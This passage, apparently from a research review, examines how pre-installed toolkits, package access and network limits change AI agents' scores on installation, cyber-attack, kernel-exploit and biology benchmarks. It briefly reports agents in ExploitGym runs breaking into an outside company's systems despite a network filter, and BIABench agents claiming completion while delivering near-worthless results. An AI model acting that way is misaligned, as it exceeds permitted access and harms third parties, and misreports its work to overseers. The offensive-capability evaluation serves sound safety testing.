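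Missing system libraries and compilers are about as common, affecting 41 of the 50 DeployBench tasks. The error message may not name what is missing. In one AnalysisBench run, an agent used all 120 of its steps trying to build WALA, a tool for analysing Java programs. It tried several versions of Java and two build systems, but the machine lacked the C++ tools that one component of WALA requires. A package can also look complete when its compiled part is missing. On ResearchEnvBench, two agents installed mmcv, an image-processing package, and `import mmcv` worked, but the project failed when it called mmcv's compiled functions. Each agent had spent over ten minutes and filled more than 11 gigabytes of disk.

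Running AI software on a graphics card requires compatible versions of the driver, Nvidia's CUDA software for running calculations on the card, the AI library and any add-ons compiled for that library. In one DeployBench task, which reproduces a 2014 paper on image generation, failures involved the wrong version of an old AI library, a missing CUDA toolkit and an outdated copy of a second library. ResearchEnvBench supplies the driver, but its agents still usually failed to run the projects.

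Abandoned software breaks because the systems around it change. GPT-5.3-Codex passed four of the ten DeployBench tasks whose code nobody has updated since 2020, and 22 of the other 41. One of the ten is SILT, a data-storage system from 2011 that relies on functions since removed from a library. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the easy errors, gave up on the rest and correctly reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that recreates the missing functions, edited eight other files, and passed. Human programmers repair old software in much the same way, so a good score on such a task reflects programming skill as well as installation skill.

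None of the five studies counts wrong package names separately. Package names are easy to get wrong because a package and the code inside it can have different names. For example, Python programmers install opencv-python with pip but load it with `import cv2`. The nearest documented error is in the WALA run, where the agent also asked for versions that do not exist.

Some agents install the tool and then can't operate it. Bouzenia and colleagues classified 182 failed runs and found this in 73 of them. In another 67, the agent got stuck building the sandbox, the tool or the project. The agents that couldn't operate the tool passed the wrong options, used commands from an outdated version, or failed to convert the project into a form the tool reads. A pre-installed toolkit would not have prevented these failures, but a custom toolkit whose commands bundle several low-level steps for a language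 model might have prevented some.

After a failed command on DeployBench, agents in successful runs read the logs or changed the command 53 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent in failed runs, where they more often waited or repeated themselves. Wang and colleagues see this as a reason to improve how agents read logs rather than just allow more steps.

### When a task needs five tools

The benchmarks mostly score one piece of software at a time, but a realistic task may need several. Suppose an agent investigating a compromised computer needs a port scanner, a packet recorder, a debugger, a decompiler and a password-auditing program. Each installs successfully with probability 0.9, and the outcomes are independent. The probability that all five work is

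0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

An agent that installs each tool successfully 90 percent of the time would be missing at least one of five tools in about 41 percent of runs. To have all five in 90 percent of runs, it would need a success rate of about 98 percent on each, because 0.9^(1/5) ≈ 0.979.

Real installations are not independent. One missing compiler can stop three tools at once, which concentrates the failures in fewer runs and leaves more runs with all five tools working. If the five tools always succeeded or failed together, the probability of having them all would be 0.9. Installing one tool can also break another by replacing a library that both use, which spreads the failures over more runs. The probability that at least one tool fails can't exceed the sum of the five separate failure probabilities, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The probability that all five work is therefore between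 0.5 and 0.9, however the failures are related.

An agent can often switch to a substitute when a tool doesn't work, which considerably improves its odds of getting everything it needs. If either of two port scanners would do the job and each installs with probability 0.9, independently, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If all five tools have a substitute like this, the agent gets a working version of each with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. But the agent will only try the second scanner if it notices that the first is broken, and agents that test a tool by printing its version number often won't notice.

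### Choosing the tool

All of these benchmarks specify the software. AnalysisBench gives the agent the tool's name and a place to get it, and DeployBench provides the code itself. An agent that installs its own tools must also choose them, as in the weather file example, and a perfect score on any benchmark in the table would not show whether it can.

Choosing its own tools can also make an agent's job easier. An agent that has to install WALA may fail because it lacks a C++ compiler, but if it only had to find bugs in a Java program, it could pick a simpler tool. A low score on installing a named tool is therefore weak evidence that the agent couldn't solve the underlying problem.

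In the benchmarks, agents have a mixed record of choosing supporting software. On ResearchEnvBench, agents often assumed that a project used a single AI library and missed a second one. They also left out small logging programs that a project needs before it will start. Wang and colleagues remark that a human can often fix such a gap with one quick install. In an EnvPilot run, an agent mistook the source code of PHP, which is written in C, for a project written in Go and prepared the wrong environment.

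Developers have also built general agents, such as Alita, that find or write their own tools during a task. To measure how well such an agent installs its own tools, an evaluator would have to set a problem without naming any software, then record which tool the agent picked and whether it got that tool running.

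## Whether pre-installed security tools still change results

Security researchers have found that toolkits written for language models greatly raised agents' scores, while removing an ordinary debugger hardly changed them.

### The Incalmo experiments

In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested six language models on ten simulated company networks of 25 to 50 machines. One network imitated the 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit bureau, in which attackers entered through a public web server and then reached the databases behind it. The researchers ran the models with and without Incalmo, a toolkit they had written. According to Anthropic's summary, no model completed a multistage attack on any network without Incalmo, and the best result was one stolen file. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four others.

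Incalmo translates a model's plans into commands. The model picks from five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or searching a machine for information, and ordinary programs, which use no language model, carry out the task. The toolkit also records every machine it finds and works out possible routes between them. The model can query these records instead of keeping pages of command output in its context.

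*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 40 networks, using Claude Sonnet 4. The agent succeeded on 37 networks with the Incalmo toolkit, and on three with only a shell and a prompt that the researchers had written with a security expert. Success meant capturing at least one important machine or data set in at least one of five trials, which is a lenient standard. With the toolkit, the agent captured every target on only nine networks, but with only a shell it captured at most 24 percent of the targets on any network.

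The shell agent's failures had little to do with missing software. The attacking machine ran Kali Linux, which includes many security tools. Singer and colleagues read the logs from several of the networks and found that 47 to 90 percent of the shell agent's actions were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and network. The agent also used the wrong commands for some relevant tasks. In one run, it issued 108 commands and accumulated about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), many of them from long file listings. The researchers suspect that this clutter makes it hard for a model to stick to a plan.

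The researchers also tested which parts of the toolkit mattered. In one version, they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 smaller ready-made commands, similar to the ones Incalmo uses internally. Ten models tried this version on ten networks, and none succeeded on any of them. The models therefore needed something to combine the commands, as well as commands that worked. Removing the models' access to the stored records did less damage, reducing their successes by between one and five networks out of ten.

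In another version, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the planning and the work of all five programs, and it failed on all three networks the researchers tried. It succeeded on all three when it replaced only the program that moves from one machine to another.

The toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. On nine of ten networks, small models using Incalmo did better than larger models using a shell. An evaluator who tested only the larger models with a shell would have concluded that language models could hardly attack such networks.

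### Custom toolkits, standard tools and bare command lines

These results don't show what an agent gains from a scanner or a debugger, because Incalmo is a custom toolkit and the agents already had the standard tools both with and without it. The results also don't show whether an agent could have installed those standard tools itself.

An agent with a bare command line has a shell, the few programs that come with a basic Linux system, and usually Python. Standard tools are the programs that human analysts use, such as port scanners and debuggers. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), observes that most traditional security tools are designed for human experts and that not all suit language-model agents.

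A custom toolkit normally lists its commands for the model and explains their options, whereas on Kali the model has to remember which program does the job and how to call it. *KaliBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool use on Kali Linux, criticises many tests of tool use for describing every tool to the model in advance, which leaves this recall untested. A model could therefore do well with a custom toolkit and badly on Kali, even if it used the same scanner in both.

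Agents can install most standard tools with a package manager. Custom toolkits are harder to find that way, but Singer and colleagues have published Incalmo's code on GitHub. An agent could copy it if it had open internet access, but not if it were limited to a mirror of Ubuntu or Python packages. Incalmo is about 8,000 lines of Python, so a strong coding agent might be able to write something similar, though Singer and colleagues did not test this.

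If a developer claims that a model can't attack a network of many machines, a test on plain Kali leaves out Incalmo, which a misuser could also download for free. However, Anthropic notes that the researchers built some of the toolkit for these scenarios, and that an attacker would need to add tools to threaten real networks. The simulated networks also had no defenders. Incalmo therefore probably raises the scores more than it would help a real attacker.

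### Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the toolkit

In 2026, Anthropic published an update comparing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Equifax simulation. Working from a shell on Kali, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for files, concluded that its environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the target network, even though the scanner was already installed. With Incalmo, the same model copied data from all 48 databases.

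Sonnet 4.5 completed the simulation from a shell on Kali. It ran a standard port scanner, identified the web server's software, recalled a well-known flaw in it and wrote its own code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic concludes that the older model could plan an attack but lacked technical knowledge and stopped trying too soon. The toolkit had compensated for these weaknesses, and the newer model needed less help.

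Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. "Completed" also means less here than it did with the toolkit, because Anthropic's example of a successful run records data from at least two databases, not all 48. On five of the nine networks in the update, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

A newer model can therefore do without a custom toolkit on one network and still depend on it on others, so an evaluator can't conclude from one success that the toolkit is unnecessary. The update stops at Sonnet 4.5, and far stronger models have come out since. They may need Incalmo on fewer networks, but a good score on a different benchmark wouldn't show this.

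### Removing a debugger and other utilities

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) took standard tools away from agents in *Patch-to-PoC*. They gave agents the published fixes for 100 security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked them to write a program for each flaw that made an unfixed kernel crash. The full set of tools let agents browse the kernel's source code, run the kernel in a virtual machine and inspect it with GDB, a debugger. GPT-5.1 Codex Max on its highest reasoning setting succeeded on 56 of the 100 flaws, and GPT-5.1 Codex on a medium setting succeeded on 47.

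The researchers then removed the debugger and told the agents not to install one. The stronger model's score fell by one, and the other's stayed at 47. In a separate experiment, they removed the command-line utilities that configure particular parts of the kernel. The stronger model dropped from 56 to 46, while the other rose from 47 to 50. The agents adapted by reading more source code and calling the kernel's functions directly from their own programs. In one case, an agent with the full set of utilities made a mistake in its code and used a utility to get around it. Without the utility, it found the mistake in the source code and fixed it.

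Pu and colleagues found neither change in the scores statistically significant. But 100 flaws are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Treating the runs with and without the utilities as independent samples, the standard error of the stronger model's drop is

√(0.56 × 0.44/100 + 0.46 × 0.54/100) ≈ 0.07,

or about 7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from a loss of about 24 points to a gain of about 4. Comparing the results flaw by flaw would probably narrow it. Chance alone also moves these scores: when the researchers repeated the original test with the stronger model, it succeeded on 52 flaws instead of 56, and 18 individual results changed.

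Before the debugger was removed, both models used it heavily, each setting breakpoints (places to pause the program) on at least 60 of the 100 flaws. In the ten successful runs the researchers read, the agent mostly used the debugger to confirm what it already suspected. How often an agent uses a tool is therefore a poor measure of whether it needs the tool.

Information mattered more than pre-installed tools. When Pu and colleagues withheld the developers' explanation of each fix and left only the changed code, the stronger model's score fell from 56 to 39 and the other's from 47 to 36. No agent triggered 13 of the flaws, and they attribute eight of these failures to a wrong or incomplete analysis of the cause, where a debugger can't help much because the agent is looking at the wrong part of the kernel.

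The agents did nearly as well without a debugger, so letting them install one could not have helped much on these flaws. They kept their other tools, though, including a custom command that compiled a program and copied it into the virtual machine. A debugger may help more with taking control of a kernel, which is harder than crashing it and requires more exact knowledge of how the kernel arranges its memory.

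Some earlier work found larger effects from tools. EnIGMA (2025), cited in *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), found that giving agents interactive versions of a debugger and a connection program helped substantially. Its agents used older models, and its tools had an interface designed for agents, so it doesn't directly contradict the kernel results.

### Plain agents on hacking challenges

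The idea that a simple agent might be enough dates back to at least 2024, when Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tested plain agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges. According to Kassianik and colleagues' summary, the findings show that prompting, tool use and repeated attempts can greatly change measured performance. The summary groups these changes together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from tools.

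Kassianik and colleagues ran newer models on Cybench in July 2026, giving the agents only a shell, Python and a way to submit answers. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.1 percent of 117 runs. The researchers classified seven failed runs as refusals, which accounts for practically all of its failures, so adding a security toolkit could hardly have raised the score.

"Only a shell and Python" describes the scaffold, not the sandbox. Kassianik and colleagues used Inspect's version of Cybench, which runs on Kali, so the agent could start any of Kali's scanners from the shell. The high score shows that GPT-5.5 didn't need a custom interface to those tools, but not that it could have managed on a machine without them pre-installed.

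Weaker models may gain more from tools that save steps. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. Kassianik and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek would have succeeded in 76.1 percent of runs with a spending limit of $0.80 per run, while it reached 86.4 percent with a limit of $2.10. Its success rate depends on its budget, and every setup command uses up some of that budget.

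Refusals can hide the effect of tools altogether. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused every run before issuing a command, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117. No toolkit would have changed those scores. Similarly, Singer and colleagues left out OpenAI's GPT-5 and "o" series models because safeguards on the public service blocked the attacks.

### ExploitGym: installation allowed, no exploitation tools supplied

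In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), agents must turn a software flaw into an attack that runs code without permission, which is harder than making a program crash. The benchmark has 898 tasks, each based on a real flaw: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To prove that its attack works, it must read a secret string that it could not otherwise reach, and a separate agent checks that it used the intended flaw.

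With a two-hour limit and the usual defences switched off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17 percent of the total) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13 percent). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15.

The researchers supplied no tools made for analysing or exploiting flaws. They list this among the benchmark's limitations and say that adding such tools might raise the scores. But the agents could install some themselves. A filter allowed them to reach Ubuntu's package servers, PyPI and the sites needed to build V8, and blocked everything else, although in July 2026 agents in ExploitGym runs at OpenAI broke into an outside company's systems. Ubuntu's packages include GDB, so an agent could probably install a debugger, but it could not get a program published only on GitHub.

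ExploitGym lets agents install their own tools, but it isn't designed to measure how this affects results. It doesn't include a second version with a pre-installed toolkit, and it doesn't report which packages the agents installed or how long that took. In a few runs, agents looked for new flaws by fuzzing, and they might have installed a fuzzer, written one or found one among the project's own files.

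Time an agent spends installing tools counts toward its two-hour limit. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 percent of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24 percent. When the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving tasks throughout, while Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 15 and stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. A pre-installed toolkit that saved ten minutes might therefore raise Mythos Preview's score, but it would do little for Opus 4.6 unless it included something the model needed and hadn't installed.

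Models fail some ExploitGym tasks for reasons other than a lack of skill or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged that a flaw could not be exploited. It may sometimes have been right, because not every task has a known solution. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. The benchmark's success count also omits some successful attacks. Mythos Preview obtained the secret string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but many of these attacks used a flaw other than the intended one.

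### AgentCyberRange: a large toolkit that agents seldom use

The *AgentCyberRange* benchmark gives agents a pre-installed toolkit and also lets them use apt and pip. In its web tasks, agents look for 110 flaws in 15 web applications. In its network tasks, they start from a few reachable addresses and try to take over as many machines as possible across eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. The researchers added tools to the usual Kali selection based on their own penetration testing experience, and wrote short instructions for using them.

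GPT-5.5, running in Codex, did best in both parts. It solved an average of 16.1 percent of the web tasks and 31.7 percent of the network tasks over three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 14.6 and 15.0 percent, although its network score excludes 12 runs that it stopped for safety reasons.

The agents made little use of the large toolkit and relied mostly on Python and curl, a common program for sending web requests. In the web tasks, only GPT-5.5 visibly used a specialist tool for finding hidden pages. In the network tasks, agents used the port scanner and the main exploit framework only occasionally. On one network, GPT-5.5 tried the exploit framework against a message server and failed, then succeeded in another attempt by writing its own code.

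The kernel experiments suggest that these counts are a poor measure of how much a tool matters. Agents there used the debugger often but did almost as well without it. An agent might also use a specialist tool only once in 500 steps and be unable to finish without it. In the network tasks, for example, agents often need a program that passes traffic through one captured machine to reach others. AgentCyberRange supplies such programs, and an agent might need to run one only once.

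Extra information helped more clearly than pre-installed tools. In the web tasks, telling GPT-5.5 which pages had flaws and what kind they were raised its score from 16.1 to 33.0 percent. In the network tasks, giving it a map of the network and details of known weaknesses raised its score from 31.7 to 46.3 percent.

The researchers gave PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for penetration testing, a handful of tasks that every other agent had failed, along with the same tools and budget. It failed them too. Like the general agents, it could scan and test for flaws but didn't search captured machines thoroughly for passwords and other clues. So custom software doesn't always help as much as Incalmo did, though a few tasks chosen because every other agent had failed them are a hard test. The researchers acknowledge that stronger tools might still improve the scores.

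### No clean test of self-installation

None of these studies tests self-installation cleanly. To do that, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks, once with a pre-installed toolkit and once with only package access.

| Study | Tools on the machine | Could the agent install more? | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer and colleagues | Kali Linux | Not part of the test | A custom toolkit and a shell | 37 of 40 networks with the toolkit, 3 of 40 without |
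| Anthropic, 2026 update | Kali Linux | Not part of the test | An older and a newer model | Newer model completes one simulation from a shell in 2 of 5 trials |
| Pu and colleagues | Debugger and kernel utilities | No, the prompt forbade installing a debugger | Runs with and without each set of tools | Small or uncertain changes |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Inspect's Cybench machine, based on Kali | Yes, according to Inspect's documentation | Models and spending limits | 94.1% for GPT-5.5 |
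| Wang, Schiller and colleagues | No exploitation tools | Yes, from Ubuntu's servers and PyPI | Models, time limits and defences | 157 and 120 of 898 tasks for the best two models |
| *AgentCyberRange* | A large set of security tools | Yes, with apt and pip | Models and hints | 16.1% of web tasks and 31.7% of network tasks for GPT-5.5 |

Comparing scores across the table can't replace the missing test. GPT-5.5 did better on AgentCyberRange's network tasks, where it had a toolkit, than on ExploitGym, where it had to install its own tools. But the tasks differ so much that we can't tell from the gap whether the toolkit helped.

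ExploitGym would be a good place to run the missing test, because the runs without pre-installed specialist tools have already been done. Researchers could install a debugger and the usual exploit-writing libraries in the sandbox, leave everything else the same and run the tasks again. If GPT-5.5 still solved about 120 tasks, package access would have been enough for that model on those tasks. If it solved many more, researchers could check the transcripts of the original runs to see whether it had tried to install the tools and failed, or had never tried.

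## Whether pre-installed scientific tools still change results

By 2023, researchers were giving language models scientific toolkits, and these early systems did far better than models with no tools. By 2026, general coding agents, which can install scientific packages themselves, were doing at least as well as biology agents on a demanding image-analysis test. Some scientific work still needs things an agent can't easily install, such as hundreds of gigabytes of data or a graphics card. A badly chosen setting can also produce a wrong answer that looks right.

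### ChemCrow, Biomni and STELLA

*ChemCrow* (2023) connected a language model to 18 tools, including web and literature search, programs that report the properties of molecules and reactions, and a link to a robotic chemistry laboratory. According to *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), experts rated ChemCrow's work 4.4 points higher than GPT-4's on a 10-point scale. GPT-4 had no tools, so the margin combines the effects of search, calculation and chemistry software. The comparison doesn't show what the chemistry software would add for an agent that already has a shell.

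Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Biomni*, built a much larger toolkit for biomedicine. They used a language model to list the tasks, software and databases needed for the research in 2,500 recent papers from bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. The toolkit has 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. They tested every specialised tool and built none for jobs that a model could do with a few lines of its own code. Newer models can write more of these tools themselves, so some of the 150 are probably no longer necessary.

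Biomni scored 74.4 percent on questions that require looking things up in biological databases, about the same as human experts, while a plainer coding agent scored 40.8 percent. Biomni has a function for each online database that turns a plain-English question into a query. Huang and colleagues had refined these functions on 45 practice questions from the same benchmark, which probably helped. The gap was much smaller on 52 very hard biology questions from a general exam for AI models. Biomni answered about nine correctly, the coding agent fewer than seven, and a model with no tools about three.

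Huang and colleagues also tried eight research tasks, such as diagnosing rare diseases. Biomni's scores were on average 43 percent higher than the coding agent's in relative terms. They were 20.4 percent higher than those of a version of Biomni that kept the toolkit but planned its work in a more conventional way. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a rough idea of how much the toolkit contributed without the better planning:

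1.43 ÷ 1.204 ≈ 1.19.

The toolkit may therefore have raised scores by about 19 percent, but this estimate could be far off because both figures are averages over very different tasks. Biomni typically used zero to four of its specialised tools and one to eight ordinary software packages per task. An agent with package access could install many of those packages itself.

Jure Leskovec, one of Biomni's developers, told Stanford (2026) that "a carpenter without tools is just a carpenter who can talk". The comparison fits a model with no tools well, but a coding agent with package access can install tools itself.

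STELLA (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to expand its own set of tools. When it can't do something, one of its four component agents finds or builds a new tool, tests it and adds it to the toolkit. When Jin and colleagues increased the number of trials ninefold, STELLA's accuracy on 50 of the hard exam questions rose from 14 to 26 percent, or from seven correct answers to 13. The new tools may account for only part of the gain, because STELLA also saves and reuses successful plans, and extra attempts alone can help.

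Jin and colleagues compared STELLA with Biomni and reported that STELLA did best on every test. STELLA scored about 54 percent on the database questions, so Biomni must have scored lower, but Huang and colleagues had measured Biomni at 74.4 percent on a sample of the same benchmark. This 20-point gap between two teams' results for the same agent is larger than many of the gains that researchers attribute to toolkits.

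*BioDyad* (2026) describes a later agent that uses Biomni's tools and data. It scores higher than every agent the paper lists from the leaderboard of BioXArena, a biomedical machine-learning benchmark. Those agents ran on various models, so the result doesn't show how much Biomni's tools contributed.

### General agents that install their own packages

The best comparison of biology agents with general ones is *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026). Pan and colleagues rebuilt its 16 tasks from published studies in which biologists used microscope images to measure things such as the number of cells or the movement of bacteria. Six agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted each task three times. Pan and colleagues scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by comparing its output files with the published results.

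| Agent | Designed for | Mean score | Median time | Median input, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General coding | 0.65 | 11.4 minutes | 994,000 |
| Codex | General coding | 0.64 | 10.3 minutes | 2,156,000 |
| DeepSeek Harness | General coding | 0.58 | 10.4 minutes | 1,245,000 |
| Biomni | Biomedical research | 0.57 | 7.4 minutes | 270,000 |
| Agentic-J | Image analysis | 0.55 | 31.7 minutes | 2,946,000 |
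| CopilotJ | Image analysis | 0.50 | 7.3 minutes | 245,000 |

A general agent had the best average, or tied for it, on 14 of the 16 tasks. The network was open, but Pan and colleagues checked the records of every run and found that agents had used it only to download packages and trained models and, in two runs, to read software documentation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the biology agents. Biomni's developers list image analysis as future work, and some of the imaging agents were designed to work with a person. The six agents differ in their prompts and planning as well as their tools. Chance also affects the results. In 40 percent of agent-task pairs, the best and worst scores from three identical attempts differed by more than 0.2. The results are good evidence that a general agent doesn't need a biology toolkit to do well on these tasks, but weaker evidence that the toolkit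 has no effect.

Biomni used about an eighth as many input tokens as Codex, which would help it under a tight token limit, and it finished sooner. Both differences could come from its short planning loop more than from its tools.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole studies. An agent gets the raw data from a published study and up to 24 hours to recreate the study's main output files. The sandbox contains Python, R and common scientific packages, including h5py, but the agent has to install most of the software specific to each study. It can use the main package registries freely and ask for access to other sites, though a language model refuses requests that might reveal the answers. The original BixBench (2025) sets shorter data-analysis problems. A multi-agent system described in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) scored 48.8 percent on them when it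 had to give open-ended answers.

Thirteen models attempted 20 studies, which had 138 output files in total. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with an average score of 0.48, meaning about half its files matched the published ones closely enough to support the same biological interpretation. Koch and colleagues used a language model to label the causes of failure, and it assigned failed software setup more often to the lowest-scoring attempts than to attempts in general.

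Among those attempts, it found fewer cases where the agent used the right method with the wrong settings. Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent has to get fairly far into an analysis before it can make that mistake. If so, wrong settings may account for a larger share of failures as agents get better at installing software.

BixBench3 has no version with the study-specific tools already installed, so it doesn't show how many failures pre-installation would prevent. Its instructions also name the tools to use, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can choose them.

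### What a network connection does not provide

An agent with an open network may still be unable to get some of the things a scientific task needs.

Licences can restrict access to software. According to the notes that accompany its code, Biomni is free to use, but some of the tools, databases and software it includes have stricter terms for commercial users. A company therefore has to check each component before copying the toolkit into a sandbox. BixBench3's sandbox comes with Cell Ranger, a program for analysing data from individual cells. Its maker, 10x Genomics, distributes it through its own website, where users have to accept a licence, so an agent can't fetch it with pip.

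Scientific data can take too long to download. The largest of Koch and colleagues' 20 studies has 241 gigabytes of raw data. A byte is eight bits, so at 100 megabits per second, a typical speed for a good home connection, the download would take

241,000 megabytes × 8 ÷ 100 megabits per second = 19,280 seconds ≈ 5.4 hours.

That is less than a quarter of BixBench3's 24-hour limit, but longer than the four hours that Pan and colleagues allowed for an entire task. At 1,000 megabits per second, the download would take about 32 minutes. The METR virtual machine ends a run after about 8 gigabytes of traffic, so the agent would get about 3 percent of the data at any connection speed. Koch and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the data in the sandbox before the run. Models still averaged 0.10 on studies with more than 100 gigabytes, compared with 0.37 on those with less than 50, so supplying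 the data doesn't remove all the difficulty of working with it.

Some evaluators leave out tasks with a lot of data. *Scientific Agents* (2026) uses 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's set of biological puzzles, and excludes any whose files exceed 500 mebibytes, about half a gigabyte. This makes the test cheaper to run, but a good score is weak evidence of how agents would cope with a large study.

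Graphics hardware is another obstacle. Pan and colleagues gave every agent a graphics card, which image-analysis models often need to run at a practical speed, but BixBench3's machines have none. An agent there could install a program that relies on one but might not finish running it in 24 hours. Koch and colleagues chose only studies they judged feasible on their machines, so the missing hardware probably had little effect on their scores, but the benchmark leaves out research that depends on graphics cards.

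Some data also require a person's approval. Several archives of human genetic data, for example, release files only to named researchers whose projects a committee has approved. An agent can't complete that process during a test, and an evaluator who has approval may not be allowed to pass the data on.

Most of these obstacles would not stop a misuser, who could leave a download running for a week, rent a graphics card and ignore a licence. But a misuser might also be unable to get restricted data.

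### Wrong settings and plausible answers

One argument for installing scientific tools in advance is that scientific mistakes are harder to notice than mistakes in security work. For example, many programs that count cells in microscope images need to know roughly how wide a cell is. If an agent enters twice the true width, the program may merge neighbouring cells and report 60 where there are 100, without showing an error. An attack program with a wrong setting usually fails, and in a benchmark such as ExploitGym the agent then has no secret string to submit.

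Security tools can also mislead, as the port scanner behind METR's proxy does. But an agent attacking a computer will usually discover its mistake when the next step fails, whereas an agent measuring cells may never see such a failure.

In BIABench, many agents didn't notice that their results were very poor. Claude Code and Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, delivered files that scored below 0.1 in seven runs, and claimed to have completed the task every time. A cell biologist rated how the agents had carried out 20 runs, on criteria such as choice of method and quality control, but the ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the results (−0.03).

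One result in Huang and colleagues' own demonstration of Biomni is suspect. The agent analysed data from wearable sensors and found that people's temperature rose after meals by 2.19 °C on average, and by as much as 15.56 °C in one person. Huang and colleagues describe the average as a rise in core body temperature, but the sensors measured skin temperature, and a 2 °C rise in core temperature would give a healthy person a fever. The sensors may have warmed up for some other reason, such as a change of clothing or a move to a warmer room. Biomni had its full toolkit and completed the analysis, so pre-installing the tools did not prevent this result.

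Even expert advice on settings had mixed effects. Pan and colleagues gave some agents a specialist's detailed protocol, with recommended methods and hints about settings. The average score rose by 0.01 or less for both models they tried. With the cheaper model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the protocol raised the score for tracking bacteria from 0.32 to 0.94 but lowered the score for counting cells from 0.83 to 0.42. Each figure is the average of three runs, so some of the change may be due to chance.

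An agent can choose the wrong cell width whether it installed the program or found it there, so silent errors are a poor reason to pre-install tools. They are a better reason to score agents against known results, as Pan and colleagues did. A stronger case for supplying things in advance is that scientific tests can need large data sets, licensed programs and graphics hardware, which the security benchmarks mostly don't.

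### Biology tests and safety claims

Tests of dangerous biological abilities may depend less on specialist software than their subject suggests. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for agents, acknowledges that agents can do most of its tasks by writing code, provided they can find and understand the relevant biological information. For such tasks, access to documentation and reference material may matter more than a toolkit like Biomni's.

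The focus on code also makes it harder to compare agents with people. ABC-Bench required its human participants to have at least two years of Python experience, but several still made coding errors, and its developers think the format may have understated the participants' abilities. An agent that outscores them may only be better at programming.

*Scientific Agents* gave its agents standard bioinformatics software, a shell and network access on the BioMysteryBench problems. It varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, but not the software or network access. Its results can therefore show whether describing the model as a bioinformatician helps, but not whether pre-installing the software does.

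## How a closed network distorts a capability score

A closed network can lower a score below the model's real ability, and an open one can raise it above, because the agent may download somebody else's answer. Researchers have measured the inflated scores several times since late 2025. They have measured how much a closed network lowers a score far less often, perhaps because careful evaluators who close the network also install the tools the tasks need. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), for example, describes a test with no network access and all packages preinstalled in the image.

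### How a closed network lowers a score

Most obviously, a closed network can leave an agent without a tool it needs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three scaffolds for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in public software, and let the sandbox contact only the model. One scaffold, OpenCode, searches code with a program called ripgrep, which it downloads the first time the agent runs a search. That download fails offline, so Liu and Han installed ripgrep in advance, then ran OpenCode without it as a check. On the 45 hardest tasks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved five fewer without ripgrep, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved two more. Chance could explain both results, since a comparison on 45 tasks would miss even a 13-point difference about half the time. The test was also mild, because the agents could still search from the command line with older programs.

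The loss is probably larger where there is no substitute. When Liu and Han ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 offline, they kept only the 53 tasks whose reference solutions don't need a network while the agent is working. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. If version 2.1 is about the same size, the reference solutions to roughly 40 percent of its tasks use the network, and running the whole benchmark offline would make many of those tasks much harder or impossible.

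Failed installations also use up the agent's allowance. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a Terminal-Bench run in which an agent repeatedly tried to build and install a Python package. Errors came back from 38.5 percent of the commands it used to set up its environment, and the package was still missing at the end. The network may not have caused those errors, but an agent on a closed network can get stuck in the same loop, with no command available that would complete the installation.

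When the token limit is tight, a few thousand tokens spent on hopeless downloads can decide whether an agent passes. Liu and Han took finished runs by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and counted a run as failed if it had used more than about 7,900 output tokens. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, the success rate fell from 82.7 to 33.7 percent. With Claude Code, which started at the same rate and used fewer tokens per run, it fell to 53.5 percent. The agents hadn't known about this limit and might have used fewer tokens if they had.

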